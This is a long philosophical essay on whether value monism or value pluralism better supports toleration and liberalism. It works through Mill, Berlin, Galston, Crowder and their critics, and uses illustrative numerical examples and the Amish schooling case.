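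Mill's argument about error works just as well with a strict measure of value. A follower of Bentham who is certain that only pleasure counts may still be wrong about what gives people pleasure. If she bans a religious sect because its long fasts look miserable, she may never find out that its members enjoy their lives more than their neighbours do. So even if Berlin is right about Mill, monists can still use the argument.

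Zakaras also reports another of Berlin's objections, that a ruler can admit he may be wrong and still repress people. A ruler who believes in one true way of life might accept that his knowledge of it is incomplete, yet worry that new experiments will corrupt people. He can easily picture the damage they might do but has only a vague idea of the benefits, so protecting the truths he already has may be the prudent policy. Lord Devlin, an English judge, made a similar argument in the late 1950s. A numerical example helps show how strong the ruler's argument is.

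### When would a monist suppress an opinion?

Suppose a government measures everything by one standard, and banning a certain opinion would gain 5 units of social order. If the opinion is true, the ban costs 100 units, because people will go on acting on an error. Let *p* be the chance that it is true. The expected cost is 100 × *p*, and the government will suppress the opinion whenever

100 × *p* < 5,

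that is, whenever it puts the chance of truth below 5 per cent. At 10 per cent the expected cost is 10, and the government tolerates the opinion. At 2 per cent the expected cost is only 2, and it suppresses the opinion. Nothing about the government's values has changed between the two cases. It has simply become more confident.

The main objection to a monist's tolerance is that it depends on an estimate. Rob Barlow's *Value Monism and its Consequences* (2013), a conference paper mostly sympathetic to monists, makes the same point about people who want to maximise one quantity. They may regret the burdens they impose on others, but whether they must reduce those burdens or compensate anyone depends on the state of the world and is not "a matter of firm moral principle".

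Mill thought that people lose something even when a suppressed opinion is false, because they stop understanding why their own view is right. If that loss is 4 units and the opinion has a 2 per cent chance of being true, the expected loss from suppressing it becomes 0.02 × 100 plus 0.98 × 4, or 5.92. This exceeds the gain of 5, so the government should tolerate the opinion. Mill also doubted that anyone could know the size of that gain without open discussion.

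| Chance the opinion is true | Cost of banning it if it is false | Expected cost of the ban | Gain in order | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 10 | 5 | Tolerate |
| 2% | 0 | 2 | 5 | Suppress |
| 2% | 4 | 5.92 | 5 | Tolerate |
| 0% | 4 | 4 | 5 | Suppress |
| 2% | 0 | 2 | 1 | Tolerate |

A determined censor can still find numbers that favour a ban, for example by accepting the claim of the eighteenth-century writer Samuel Johnson that truth always survives persecution. If Johnson is right, the loss from banning a true opinion is much less than 100, because the truth will soon return. Mill called Johnson's claim a pleasant falsehood. He said the Reformation broke out at least twenty times before Luther, and the authorities crushed it each time.

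His better reply is that even wise people can get these estimates wrong. Mill considered the Roman emperor Marcus Aurelius the gentlest of rulers and among the wisest. Marcus thought that belief in the old gods held society together, and he found the story of a crucified God incredible. He estimated a large gain in order and a tiny chance that Christianity was true, so he persecuted the Christians. If he could get *p* so badly wrong, an ordinary minister should be wary of his own estimate.

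Suppose officials want to ban a hundred opinions and give each a 2 per cent chance of being true. Each ban does 5 units of good by improving order, but banning a true opinion does 100 units of harm. If the officials are right, about two of the opinions are true, so the bans do 500 units of good and about 200 of harm, a net gain of about 300. But if the officials are overconfident and ten of the opinions are true, the harm rises to 1,000, a net loss of 500. A monist who knows this should stop weighing each ban separately and should take away officials' power to do so. The government would then tolerate even opinions that look almost certainly false, on purely utilitarian grounds.

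That is probably the best version of Mill's case, but it depends on how often censors are wrong, and he did not show this. His examples of Socrates, Jesus and the early Christians are remembered because their persecutors made terrible mistakes, whereas most suppressed opinions are forgotten, and many were presumably false. Other utilitarians could therefore share his standard but reject his conclusion, as James Fitzjames Stephen did in his attack on *On Liberty*. Still, a censor who claims to be rarely wrong faces the problem Mill began with, because only free discussion could show that the claim is true.

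### Is a pluralist's tolerance any less conditional?

A pluralist minister cannot do this calculation, since she believes truth and order have no common unit. She still has to decide whether to ban a pamphlet that might start a riot. She will let it circulate if it is probably right and the riot would break a few windows, but she may not if it is almost certainly false and the riot would kill hundreds. Her decision changes somewhere between these cases, even if she can't say at what percentage. Her tolerance therefore depends on the facts as much as the monist's does, and the public may find it harder to tell when she will withdraw it.

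She could avoid this by refusing to suppress any opinion, however dangerous. But she would then always be putting free expression above order, which is the kind of fixed ranking that pluralists reject. Zakaras notices the same problem in Galston's theory, because any categorical protection it gives to certain freedoms is probably inconsistent with value pluralism. A pluralist can give free speech very great weight and support a constitution that prevents her from making the decision herself, but a utilitarian can do both too.

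A pluralist minister who bans the pamphlet will admit that people have lost something the gain in order does not replace. That may make her more reluctant to do it again. But the monist who does the calculation also counts a loss, since she subtracts the expected harm of suppressing a truth before she decides. Berlin's complaint applies best to rulers who think nothing of value is lost.

### Kant and Dworkin on the unity of value

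Some monists do not maximise anything, and they can be tolerant on principle. They believe that all true values or principles fit together and include a duty to respect other people as free and equal. Barlow points out that this duty would bind them even if they were completely certain of their moral views, and even if the people they had to tolerate were demonstrably wrong, so it holds however low *p* is.

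Kant is the obvious candidate for a tolerant monist. Luke MacInnis (2015) reads him as treating unity among principles as a goal that we pursue and never reach. MacInnis calls this "asymptotic" monism, after curves that approach a line without ever touching it, and contrasts it with "axiomatic" monism. The second name suggests Euclid, who derived everything from axioms that nobody was supposed to question. A ruler who thinks of morality in this way can treat a dissenter as someone who has made a mistake in a proof. But if we never reach unity among our principles, every existing system of principles is unfinished, including the ruler's.

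Kant's political writings partly support this. In his 1784 essay on enlightenment, he said that no assembly of clergy may bind itself and its successors to an unchangeable creed, because that would prevent later generations from correcting its errors. He wanted scholars to be free to criticise religion and law in print. But he also thought that subjects must obey while they argue, and he denied them any right to rebel. His reasons therefore protect published criticism much better than they protect ways of life that disobey the law. The asymptotic view is also open to the objection that a party can admit it has not reached the truth, yet still claim to be closer than its opponents and ask why they should hold everyone back. Kant could resist this because he believed that there are no moral experts, but that belief is not part of the asymptotic view.

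Ronald Dworkin, an American legal philosopher, defended the unity of value in *Justice for Hedgehogs* (2011). He held that values, properly understood, support one another, and that we work out what each one means partly by asking how it fits with the rest. For example, he denied that a law against murder takes away any liberty, even though it stops people from doing something they may want to do. He understood liberty as the freedom a government would be wrong to restrict, and nobody has a right to kill. Liberty and security do not conflict in this case, because his definition of liberty already takes other people's lives into account.

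Pluralists find this too convenient. Barlow describes a very similar view, "coherence perfectionism", and the reply Berlin would make to it. A theorist who defines liberty as personal autonomy, and says that losing any other freedom is no loss of real liberty, has hidden the loss by changing the meaning of the word. The objection is weak in the case of murder, because hardly anyone thinks that someone stopped from committing murder has lost something valuable. It is stronger when a government takes a farmer's land to build a hospital. The farmer may agree that the hospital is just and still feel less free. Officials who accept a theory on which he has lost no liberty will be less inclined to apologise to him.

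Dworkin's theory nevertheless strongly protects religion and private life. He thought that each person has a responsibility to make something of their own life, that nobody else can take over this responsibility, and that a government must respect it in everyone. A state that forces atheists into church violates it even if God exists, however confident the state is and however much order it would gain. This protection is firmer than one that depends on Mill's calculation or the pluralist minister's judgement, although Dworkin believed that there are right answers about how to live.

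### What the monist values

The guarantee comes from what Dworkin thought the right answers were. A different unified system might have the salvation of souls at its centre and give the state a duty to bring people to the true faith. It would be exactly as monist as Dworkin's. Scott Aikin and Robert Talisse, two American philosophers, make this point by comparing three monists, whose single values are conformity, diversity and autonomy. They conclude that what people value matters, and how many things they value does not. (They add a despot who is a pluralist.)

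The three would govern differently. Someone who values only conformity has a reason to suppress every unusual way of life, including harmless ones. Someone who values only autonomy has a reason to let people choose, and will object mainly to parents or priests who prevent others from choosing. Someone who values only diversity is less reliably tolerant than she sounds. She will welcome a new sect, but if an old one is dying out because its children keep leaving, she has a reason to stop them, since she wants many ways of life to exist whether or not each person is free to choose one.

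The comparison refutes the claim that monism itself produces intolerance. It leaves open the weaker claim that most actual monists have valued things closer to conformity than to autonomy. Barlow suggests that Berlin's historical evidence does not separate kinds of monist, and that to blame monism he would have to compare monists whose doctrines include respect for other people with those whose doctrines do not. If only the doctrines without such respect led to tyranny, their moral content would be to blame rather than their monism.

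Religion is an important test because many monists in history have believed in one God, and George Crowder has asked whether monotheists must be intolerant. Belief in one God does not settle whether there is one basic value, since God might care about both justice and mercy and leave people to struggle with the conflict. Belief in one true faith also does not settle how believers should treat everyone else. John Locke, who was certain that Christianity was true, argued in 1689 that rulers cannot save souls by force, because God wants sincere faith and threats produce only outward obedience. His argument assumes that there is a right way to worship, since otherwise sincerity about it would be pointless.

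Locke's tolerance had limits too. He excluded atheists because he thought nobody could trust their promises. His critic Jonas Proast, a clergyman, answered that force might work indirectly, by making people consider arguments they would otherwise ignore. If Proast was right, Locke needed another reason for tolerance. Mill thought that the first Protestants were about as intolerant as the Church they had left, and that minorities began to plead for the right to differ when they saw that they would never become majorities. Zakaras calls toleration "genuine" only if it "persists even as power relationships change". By that test, a sect that asks for tolerance only while it is weak is not genuinely tolerant. Locke's argument meets the test because it gives a powerful church the same reason for restraint as a weak one.

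### How a monist can learn from mistakes

Tolerance is worth more if people can also discover that their policies have failed, and a single measure of value makes this easier. A town council of Bentham's followers might close the taverns on Sundays because they expect this to make people happier. If a year later the townspeople are lonelier and drink just as much at home, the policy has failed by the council's own standard, and an honest member has to say so. A council of pluralists could answer that the town has lost some pleasure but gained in piety and family life. They may be right, but having several values makes it easier to find one that the policy has served.

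The advantage disappears if the measure is vague or the deadline keeps moving. If Mill's "happiness" covers as much as Berlin thought, almost any result could count as an increase in it. A revolutionary party can likewise explain each year's misery as a stage on the way to future happiness, and no evidence can disprove that explanation before then.

A different weakness of a precise measure is that it cannot show whether it measures the right thing. Suppose the council brings up children to want very little, and they grow into contented adults who never read a book or leave the town. Someone may object that these adults have missed much of what makes a life good. A council that is certain only pleasure matters will ask whether they are unhappy, hear that they are not, and dismiss the objection. Measuring pleasure lets its members correct their beliefs about what causes pleasure, but not their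 belief that nothing else matters.

Mill revised the measure he inherited. In an essay that Zakaras discusses, Mill blamed Bentham's narrow picture of what people want on his inability to imagine minds unlike his own. Mill's picture was wider because he took seriously the experiences that Bentham's theory had left out. Monists who believe in a coherent set of values can make similar revisions. Barlow explains that when they meet a value that does not fit, they can either decide that it is not a genuine value or adjust the rest of the set to make room for it. Monists who always reject the new value will never learn anything from the people they disagree with.

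Institutions can build in some of this self-correction without giving up their certainty. Mill called the Roman Catholic Church the most intolerant of churches, yet he noted with approval that it declared no one a saint until it had patiently heard a "devil's advocate" argue against the candidate. The advocate could argue that the candidate was a fraud, but not that there were no saints.

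## If no way of life ranks highest, must the state leave people free?

Monists who want people to be free have to count freedom, or something that depends on it, among the things they value. Pluralists have often hoped for a more direct argument. If several ways of life are good and none is the best, no ruler can know the one right way for everybody to live, so it may seem that he has no right to impose any. Berlin argued for something like this from the fact that people have to choose between values. Galston argued for it by asking what could justify state coercion.

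### From having to choose to being free to choose

In a few sentences near the end of his 1958 lecture, Berlin said that in ordinary life we choose "between ends equally ultimate", and can realise some only by sacrificing others. He thought this was why people value the freedom to choose so highly. If they were sure that a perfect society would one day reconcile all their ends, they would no longer need to choose, and the freedom to do so would lose its central importance. Since he believed that no such society was possible, he concluded that freedom is an end in itself and not a need that people will outgrow.

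The argument moves from the claim that people *must* choose to the claim that they *should be free* to choose. John Gray, a political philosopher who accepted Berlin's pluralism, rejected this step. *Liberalism and Pluralism*, a doctoral thesis by Charles Boutland (2017), illustrates Gray's objection with death. Everyone must die, but nobody infers that death is valuable or that governments should promote it. Berlin could answer that people want to make their own choices, whereas most do not want to die. That is true, but the argument then rests on what people want rather than on the fact that choice is unavoidable.

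It also matters who chooses. If a young woman could succeed in music or in law but has time for only one career, she, her father or a ministry of labour could make the choice. Berlin's premise is only that somebody has to give something up. Even if the ministry sends her to law school, she will still have to choose between ultimate values every day, for example when deciding whether to obey the ministry or defy it. No government can abolish this kind of choice, so it needs no protection. Liberals want to protect the range of options a person may choose from, which can shrink almost to nothing while she still has to choose.

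Boutland imagines a restaurant where every dish is good and no dish is comparable with any other. He asks why the customers should care about ordering for themselves, since the waiter could hand out the dishes at random and nobody would get a worse one. The natural answer is that customers differ. One is a vegetarian and another had fish yesterday, so some dishes are better than others for a particular customer, even though the dishes have no general ranking. A follower of Bentham would give the same reason for letting customers order, and it is close to the opposite of Berlin's.

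Another of Berlin's remarks supports his conclusion better. Describing what liberals from Erasmus onwards had wanted to defend, he said that to block every door but one, however noble the prospect beyond it, is to forget that a man is "a being with a life of his own to live". Anyone who accepts this has a reason to leave people free. That reason would be just as good if all values were compatible, because people would still have lives of their own to live.

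Pluralism does take away one excuse for suspending freedom. A revolutionary who thinks that conflict between values is temporary can treat the need for freedom as temporary too, but someone who thinks the conflict is permanent cannot. This doesn't settle how much freedom people should have now, and Berlin did not claim that it did. He wrote that liberty "must be weighed against the claims of many other values", such as equality, justice and public order, and he approved of compelling children to go to school. A few paragraphs later he referred to the measure of negative liberty that pluralism "entails", without explaining how much that was or why it followed.

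Boutland also quotes a more practical argument from Berlin's later work. Since people give incompatible answers to moral questions, they must compromise to avoid destructive conflict, so some toleration, "however reluctant", is indispensable. This is a good reason for tolerance where rival groups are strong enough to hurt one another, but a much weaker reason to tolerate a small sect, because a government with enough police can avoid conflict by suppressing the sect.

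### Crowder's six links and the reply to them

In 1994 George Crowder published a paper arguing that pluralism gives no support to liberalism. He examined six values that might connect the two doctrines: tolerance, freedom of choice, humanity, diversity, personal autonomy, and truth together with truthfulness. For each one, he asked whether pluralism supports the value and whether the value supports liberalism. He thought that pluralism supports none of the first five, and that the sixth does not support liberalism. The sixth might fail to do so because a dictator can truthfully tell his subjects that they must give up their liberty for order.

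Crowder's main objection to the other links was that a pluralist must regard each of these values as only one among many. If pluralism gives people a reason to value diversity, it also gives them a reason to value social solidarity, which a government might promote by discouraging unusual ways of life. Crowder thought that a pluralist could always ask "why not the illiberal option?" and would have no answer, because her reasons don't settle which value should take priority and she can only consult her own preferences.

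Berlin and Williams (1994), in *Pluralism and Liberalism*, answered that Crowder had confused two claims. They thought it obviously true that reason does not require any single value to prevail in every case, but obviously false that reason gives no guidance on which value should prevail in a *particular* case. They saw no ground for calling a judgement about a particular case less rational than a rule such as "justice always comes before loyalty". People who disagree about the cases are at least as likely to disagree about the rule. They added that some public questions are better settled by simple rules that everyone can read, but that no mechanical procedure can identify those questions.

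This also answers the complaint that liberty or diversity is only one value among many. A liberal does not have to show that liberty always outweighs other values. She needs a better case for it in the dispute at hand than her opponents have for whatever they set against it. If a minister wants to close the newspapers to protect national unity, a pluralist can agree that unity is valuable and still argue that the newspapers do it little damage, and that without them nobody will find out what the minister is doing. As Berlin and Williams said, anybody can ask "why not the illiberal option?", and Crowder had not shown that pluralists find the question harder to answer than other people do.

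Their reply shows that a pluralist can consistently be a liberal, but not that pluralism favours liberalism, because the minister can weigh the same values in the same way and decide that the country is in too much danger to allow a free press. Berlin and Williams were impatient with arguments this abstract. They expected people to learn more about liberalism's strengths from history and from what its actual enemies have offered instead.

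Berlin and Williams also declined to defend the link through tolerance. They agreed with Crowder in rejecting that argument, which he had attributed to Steven Lukes, and said only that pluralism and tolerance are no doubt connected, but "by no means" simply. Berlin was less cautious in conversation. In *Unfinished Dialogue*, a book of his exchanges with Beata Polanowska-Sygulska that Boutland quotes, he said that being a pluralist "commits you to toleration of diverse views" and to understanding them. But understanding a view is not enough to make someone tolerate it, since an inquisitor can understand heresy very well and use that knowledge to recognise it.

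Crowder soon began to change his mind, and he later argued for liberalism from two of the values he had tested, diversity and autonomy.

### Galston's presumption of liberty

As a young man Galston was a passionate reader of Aristotle, who believed that one way of life is the best for human beings and that the political community should direct all other associations. In a discussion held in Washington, which appears in Pew Research Center's *Value Pluralism and the Challenges of Freedom* (2002), he explained that he had come to doubt both claims. His book *Liberal Pluralism*, published the same year, contains an argument that can be set out in four steps:

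1. Above a minimum standard of decency there are many good ways of life, and no single ordering of the values in them is uniquely rational.
2. Nobody can therefore give a reason, binding on every individual, for adopting one particular ordering.
3. A restrictive policy has no rational basis if its justification includes the claim that one ordering is uniquely rational.
4. It is therefore unreasonable for the state to impose any single solution on its citizens.

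A pluralist can hardly dispute the third step. If no ordering is uniquely rational, a policy that presupposes such an ordering rests on a falsehood. The fourth step is a much stronger claim, because a state may have reasons for its policy that do not involve any ordering.

Galston thought that states may sometimes coerce people, but he defended a "robust though rebuttable" presumption in favour of letting individuals and groups live as they see fit, within a broad range of legitimate ways of life. The burden of proof falls on the government. According to Nicholas Wolterstorff, a philosophical theologian at Yale who summarised the book at the Washington discussion, Galston usually named two kinds of reason that can rebut the presumption: the security of individuals and the unity of the political community.

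He most wanted to protect "expressive liberty", the ability of individuals and associations to act on their deepest beliefs about what gives life meaning and value. His examples of people who had wanted it were the persecuted Jews of fifteenth-century Spain and Portugal and gay people in the United States. Expressive liberty is narrower than the liberty to do whatever one likes, because a driver who wants to park on a street corner, for example, is not usually acting on such a belief.

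Galston, in *Expressive liberty, moral pluralism, political pluralism* (1999), drew on legal disputes about schools. An order of Catholic nuns challenged an Oregon law that required nearly all children to attend public schools, and the Supreme Court struck it down in 1925. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the Court sided with the Old Order Amish, a Christian farming people who live apart from much of modern society, against a state law that kept children in school until they were sixteen. The Amish had objected that high school would undermine their faith and their community. Galston inferred that the state may require parents to educate their children and may set some minimum content, but that parents have wide discretion over how to do it.

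The Amish case is a good test of his argument, because a state could defend the same law in different ways:

| Reason for keeping Amish children in school until sixteen | Does it depend on one ordering of values being uniquely rational? |
|---|---|
| A modern, educated life is the best life for everyone | Yes |
| Some of the children will leave the Amish and will need other skills | No |
| Citizens need to understand the laws they vote on | No |
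| Children who go to school together will get on better as adults | No |

Pluralism counts only against the first reason. Galston would answer the others with evidence. He noted that American Protestants in the nineteenth century feared that Catholic immigrants would undermine democracy, but the immigrants became loyal citizens who were unusually good at local politics. He also cited Sidney Verba, Kay Schlozman and Henry Brady, who found that fundamentalist churches give political skills to members who have little money or education. If such findings hold for other groups, the state has less need to interfere with those groups. But a monist could draw the same conclusion from the same findings.

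Wolterstorff agreed with Galston about the presumption but doubted that Galston's argument would persuade the people it was meant to reassure. Galston wanted a defence of liberal democracy that both religious and secular citizens could accept. But many Jews, Christians and Muslims believe that the highest good for everyone is to stand in the right relation to God. An Amish father probably does not think that his life is one of many good lives with no ranking among them. He may welcome the Court's decision but reject the philosophy Galston used to support it. Galston's remarks suggest that this objection would not have made him give up his premise, because he insisted that a political philosophy needs claims about what is true, even if some turn out to be mistaken.

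### Reasons that need no ranking

In *Value pluralism does not support liberalism* (2009), the American philosopher Richard Arneson rejected Galston's presumption in favour of liberty. He argued that pluralism creates no such presumption, so there is no point in asking what might limit it. Arneson accepted that one might still ask whether public order would survive if most citizens came to *believe* that pluralism entitled them to live as they liked. But he thought this was an empirical question, which philosophers cannot answer by argument.

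Boutland describes the imaginary ruler in Arneson's argument, a "Brechtian Stalinist". This ruler does not believe in one true way of life. He restricts freedom because he thinks that people left free will diverge, lose their solidarity, and end up in conflicts that cause many objectively bad things. He can accept the first three steps of Galston's argument, since his policy does not depend on any ranking of good lives. Galston could object that oppression is itself one of the great evils, so the ruler is causing the kind of harm he claims to prevent. This is a good objection, but it leads to a dispute about which harm is worse and whether free people behave as badly as the ruler expects. He is probably wrong about both, but showing this would require studying societies more than the structure of value.

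Robert Talisse's *Does Value Pluralism Entail Liberalism?* (2010) also concludes that Galston's attempt to rescue Berlin's project fails. In a later passage that Boutland quotes, Talisse says that a state can consistently promote a single way of life without making "any claims at all" about the value of others. For example, a government might pay people to farm in the mountains because it wants someone to live near the border, without thinking that farmers live better than bakers. Promoting a way of life is milder than forcing people into it, but the same point applies to force, since a state can conscript a pianist without claiming that soldiers lead better lives than musicians.

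Galston can reply that these governments still have to meet the burden of proof, but it is unclear why pluralism should place the burden on them. If no reason binding on everyone favours farming over baking, perhaps no such reason favours a society where people choose between the two over one where the government assigns them. A ruler told that reason cannot settle the matter may conclude that he is free to settle it himself. To rebut him, one has to say that coercion needs a justification and leaving people alone does not. Most liberals believe this, and they may be right, but it is a belief about liberty that Galston has to add to pluralism.

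Berlin and Williams's account of reason makes Galston's argument harder to defend. If people cannot reason about values, an official cannot show that one life is better than another, but a liberal cannot show that liberty deserves priority either. If people can reason about particular cases, as Berlin and Williams held, a liberal can defend liberty, but an official can sometimes defend the claim that a certain life would be better for a certain person. The official would be judging her talents and circumstances, as a careers adviser does, without ranking lives in general. Galston's argument excludes only a ranking that is supposed to bind everyone, so it does not exclude the official's judgement.

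Stephen Macedo, a political theorist at Princeton who spoke at the Washington discussion, thought that the presumption conflicts with pluralism. Galston wanted public policy to accommodate diverse ways of life as far as possible. Suppose a church wants to expand in a street where the planning rules forbid it. A pluralist should weigh several values in the particular case, including worship, quiet and the right of residents to make rules together. Macedo complained that Galston heavily favours one side before the weighing begins. A pluralist may adopt a presumption without contradicting herself, because a presumption can be overcome and so is less rigid than a fixed ranking. But she needs a reason to adopt Galston's presumption in particular, since a planner could equally propose one in favour of quiet streets.

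### Moving someone to a life that is no worse

Incommensurability might still give the state some reason not to interfere. Raz's example of a choice between law and music, in which neither career is better and they are not equally good either, can test this. Suppose a ministry of labour takes a successful clarinettist out of her orchestra and makes her a successful lawyer earning 80,000.

Neither she nor the ministry can say that the move has made her life better or worse. If nothing else mattered, there would be no reason for or against the move, and almost any objection, such as the cost of retraining her, would be enough to decide the matter in her favour. But governments usually have some purpose. If the town is short of lawyers, the ministry has a reason to move her, and the incommensurability of music and law gives her no reason against it.

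Because the careers are not exactly equal, a series of moves can leave her worse off even if no single move does. Suppose she begins as a lawyer on 81,000. The ministry moves her into music, which is no worse, and a year later moves her back into law on 80,000, which is no worse than music. She now has her old job with 1,000 less a year. This could not have happened if music and law at 81,000 had been exactly equal, because law at 80,000 would have been worse than both. So pluralists have a reason to distrust officials who are allowed to make any change that is not for the worse. The reason is rather weak, since the ministry could avoid the problem by comparing each new job with all her earlier ones, and people who choose for themselves can end up worse off in the same way.

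Most people would object to the ministry on other grounds. The clarinettist has practised since she was seven, her friends are in the orchestra, and she thinks of herself as a musician. Being a lawyer may be as good a life, but it is not hers. This objection holds even if the two careers are not incommensurable. Suppose Regan was right that such careers can always be ranked, and law on 80,000 is slightly better than music. Hardly anyone would conclude that the ministry may then move her. Her claim to run her own life protects her, and a monist such as Dworkin would defend that claim as firmly as a pluralist would. A follower of Bentham would at least count her misery against the move.

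### Lives that are plainly bad

Pluralists like Galston believe that good and bad are objective, so they do not think that every life is as good as any other. If a man gambles away his wages each week and spends his evenings alone and bored, but harms nobody else, an official can say that this is a bad life without saying which life is best. The official can then offer him a choice between a farm, a choir and a night school, provided that he gives up gambling. Pluralism gives no reason to reject this plan, though Mill would have opposed it.

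Expressive liberty does not help the gambler much either. He does not gamble from any conviction about the meaning of life, and he may say he wishes he could stop. The Amish father therefore has a stronger claim than the gambler to be left alone. Someone who cares most about integrity might accept this result, but liberals have usually wanted to protect people who drift through life as well as people with deep beliefs.

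The gap matters because people who suppress a way of life generally think it is bad. Pluralism would restrain them only once they recognised that it was good. Much therefore depends on where officials draw the line between good and bad lives. Boutland notes that Galston's list of great evils included death, suffering, oppression and isolation. An official who took the list literally could close a hermitage, although, as Boutland objects, some monks regard isolation as essential to a worthwhile life.

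Arneson finds it odd that pluralists cannot rank the great goods but can identify the great evils and rank them below the goods. This is less of a problem than he suggests. The legal philosopher Leslie Green points out in his review of Galston's book, *Liberal Pluralism*, that Galston believes only that some values are incommensurable, not all. One arrangement may also be better than another in some respects and worse in none. A pluralist can therefore say without contradiction that starving is worse than any decent life. But each ranking she accepts gives officials another possible ground for coercion, so pluralists who answer Arneson this way weaken their presumption of liberty.

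### Galston's reply: you may choose an unfree life, but only for yourself

Galston's best answer is his response to Gray, who had argued that liberty is only one good among many and that illiberal societies need not be inferior to liberal ones. According to Green, Galston distinguished between a "defensive" and an "offensive" use of pluralism. A woman who enters a strict convent can use pluralism defensively. If a neighbour tells her that she is wasting her life, she can reply that obedience and prayer are genuine goods and that nobody has shown her choice to be unreasonable. She cannot use the same argument offensively, to force her sister to join or to stop a nun who has lost her faith from leaving.

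Galston supported this distinction by imagining a group, A, that wants to coerce a person, B. If A says the coercion is for B's own good, B can answer that her present life is also good and that no ranking places A's above it. If A says the coercion is for A's good, Galston asks why B should agree to serve merely as a means to A's well-being. B's answer in the first case relies on pluralism, but in the second she relies on a moral principle about how people may treat one another, which Kant also held.

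This argument is stronger than the one from the absence of a binding reason, because Galston says openly what he adds to pluralism. It gives a good reason to reject one common kind of paternalism to people who already believe that coercion must be justifiable to its victims. But it does not cover everything a state might do. Taxpayers and conscripts serve other people's good, and most liberals accept some taxation and, in an emergency, some conscription. Galston has to allow for this through his exceptions for security and unity, which Arneson's ruler would also invoke. The argument also does not convince anyone who thinks B may serve as a means.

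Green adds that even where Galston's conclusion is right, it often does not depend on pluralism. Galston counts a practice as tolerated when the state does not forbid it by force, and most plausible theories of value support at least a presumption against using force in this way. Mill, for example, defended tolerance of Mormon polygamy on utilitarian grounds. Religious groups often want more than to be left alone, such as tax credits for their schools or freedom from regulation of their teachers, and a right to be left alone does not obviously include a right to other people's support.

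The "defensive" argument is weakest when parents make choices for their children. Galston thinks that groups need not respect every liberal right internally, but that their members must have an effective right to leave, not just a formal one. Green accepts the principle but doubts that Galston applies it consistently. He sees a moral difference between dropping out of school and taking someone else out. An Amish father who keeps his daughter at home acts on his own convictions, but he also shapes her life. Galston's claim that parents usually understand their children better than officials do may be true, but it concerns knowledge and would favour leaving the choice to parents even if there were only one value. Green doubts that it holds for the religious parents of a sceptical child, or for hearing parents whose child is deaf.

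The daughter's right to leave may itself require more schooling. If she stops at fourteen and knows only farm work, she will struggle to leave even if nobody stops her. To have a real chance of leaving, she might need to learn about other ways of life and gain the skills to live them, which is what her parents fear. Liberals disagree about how far the state should go. Daniel Weinstock's *Value Pluralism, Autonomy and Toleration* contrasts liberals who support extensive parental rights over education with those who are suspicious of them. The first group treats autonomy as one value among others and thinks a life of deference to tradition can be good even if the person living it has never examined it.

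## Does respecting many values require diversity and personal autonomy?

The dispute over the Amish daughter's schooling would be easier to settle if pluralists had a reason to promote personal autonomy as well as to permit it. George Crowder once denied that pluralism supports liberalism, but he came to think that pluralists do have such a reason, and in later books he looked for guidance in the idea of pluralism itself. He now thinks that people who take the plurality of values seriously should want a society with diverse values and citizens who can choose among them. In *Isaiah Berlin in the Twenty-First Century* (2025), he still defends an updated "liberal pluralism" and applies it to subjects from populism to climate change.

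### Making room for more values

According to Maria Dimova-Cookson (2021), in *The problem of value pluralism*, a review of Crowder's 2020 book of the same name, he wants a society to combine multiplicity with coherence. Multiplicity means offering people the widest possible range of values. Coherence means narrowing that range to suit the aims of a particular person or community. His argument runs roughly as follows:

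1. There are many basic values, and no general rule ranks one above another.
2. A society should make room for as many basic values as it coherently can. *(Not part of pluralism.)*
3. Liberal societies make room for more of them than other societies do.
4. Societies should therefore be liberal.

A pluralist could also deny step 3, a factual claim that historians could in principle check. Step 2 is a moral claim, and Daniel Weinstock explains in *Value Pluralism, Autonomy and Toleration* why pluralists are not entitled to it. Pluralists claim to describe what values there are, and such a description does not imply that anyone should bring about as many of them as possible. A theory could recommend this, perhaps because variety is beautiful or pleases God, but Weinstock thinks it would be a different theory from pluralism. Matthew Moore, an American political theorist, also denied in 2009 that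 pluralism by itself supports liberal politics.

The objection is a little too quick, because calling knowledge a value already implies that people have some reason to pursue it. Each basic value therefore gives a society a reason to make room for it. But pluralism does not supply an extra reason for variety. Suppose a town with a good library can afford either to improve it or to build its first football pitch. Knowledge is a reason to improve the library, and play is a reason to build the pitch. Crowder also needs to claim that the pitch has an advantage because it adds a value the town lacks. Many people would agree, but a pluralist could reject this claim without contradicting herself.

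Critics have also asked Crowder why people need many options when a few good ones would do. According to Dimova-Cookson, he answers that nobody can be certain which options are good, and that multiplicity counts against authoritarian systems, which severely narrow the range of values they allow. The point about uncertainty is close to Mill's defence of experiments in living, and it would hold equally well if there were only one basic value. The point about authoritarian systems will satisfy people who already think such systems are bad, but the argument was supposed to give pluralists a reason to think so.

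### Ten values or four

Suppose one society protects ten values weakly and another protects four strongly. In the first, the churches are open but nearly empty, children have an hour of music a week, and neighbours are friendly but seldom help one another. The second society's four values are piety, learning, beauty and solidarity. Its people fill the churches, sing well and look after their sick, but they have little liberty or privacy.

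In his introduction to Berlin's *Concepts and Categories* (1978), Bernard Williams gave arguments both for a society with many values and for one with fewer. He reasoned that a society organised around one value has to ignore or stifle many others that are just as real. "More, to this extent, must mean better", he wrote. But he added that some values become "very pale" in too much company, because a person or a society can take only a limited number of values seriously.

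Invented scores for how deeply each society protects its values show why the choice is hard:

| Society | Values it protects | Number of values | Depth of each, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thin | All ten | 10 | 2 |
| Deep | Four of the ten | 4 | 8 |
| Deep, with one more | The same four and a fifth | 5 | 8 |

Pluralists cannot rank the thin and deep societies by their total points. Multiplying gives the thin society 20 points and the deep one 32, but comparing these totals assumes that a point of piety is worth as much as a point of privacy, and pluralists deny that values share a common unit. They can still compare the societies one value at a time. If one society does at least as well as another on every value and better on some, it is better as far as these values go. By this test, the society with five values is better than the one with four. The test cannot rank the thin and deep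 societies, because the thin one is ahead on six values and the deep one on four.

Having more values is therefore clearly better only when a society can add one without losing any of another. A government that bans a minority's music for no reason could allow it without giving up any other value, so Crowder's argument works well against that ban. But pluralists believe that basic values often conflict, and in those cases counting values does not show which society is better.

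Even if a pluralist can count values without comparing their worth, she has to decide where one value ends and the next begins. If free speech, free worship and free movement are three values instead of one called liberty, the thin society's lead over the deep one grows from six to eight, although neither society has changed. Weinstock notices a similar problem. He could never live as a monk in a Shinto temple, but if the value of that life is contemplation, he can probably find it closer to home. Whether his own society lacks something therefore depends on how one describes what the monk has.

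Crowder could say that the thin society has sacrificed too much coherence. That may be right, but the people of the deep society can also appeal to coherence, by arguing that their four values suit one another. Pluralism supplies no rule for how much variety to give up for coherence, so that is a matter of judgement.

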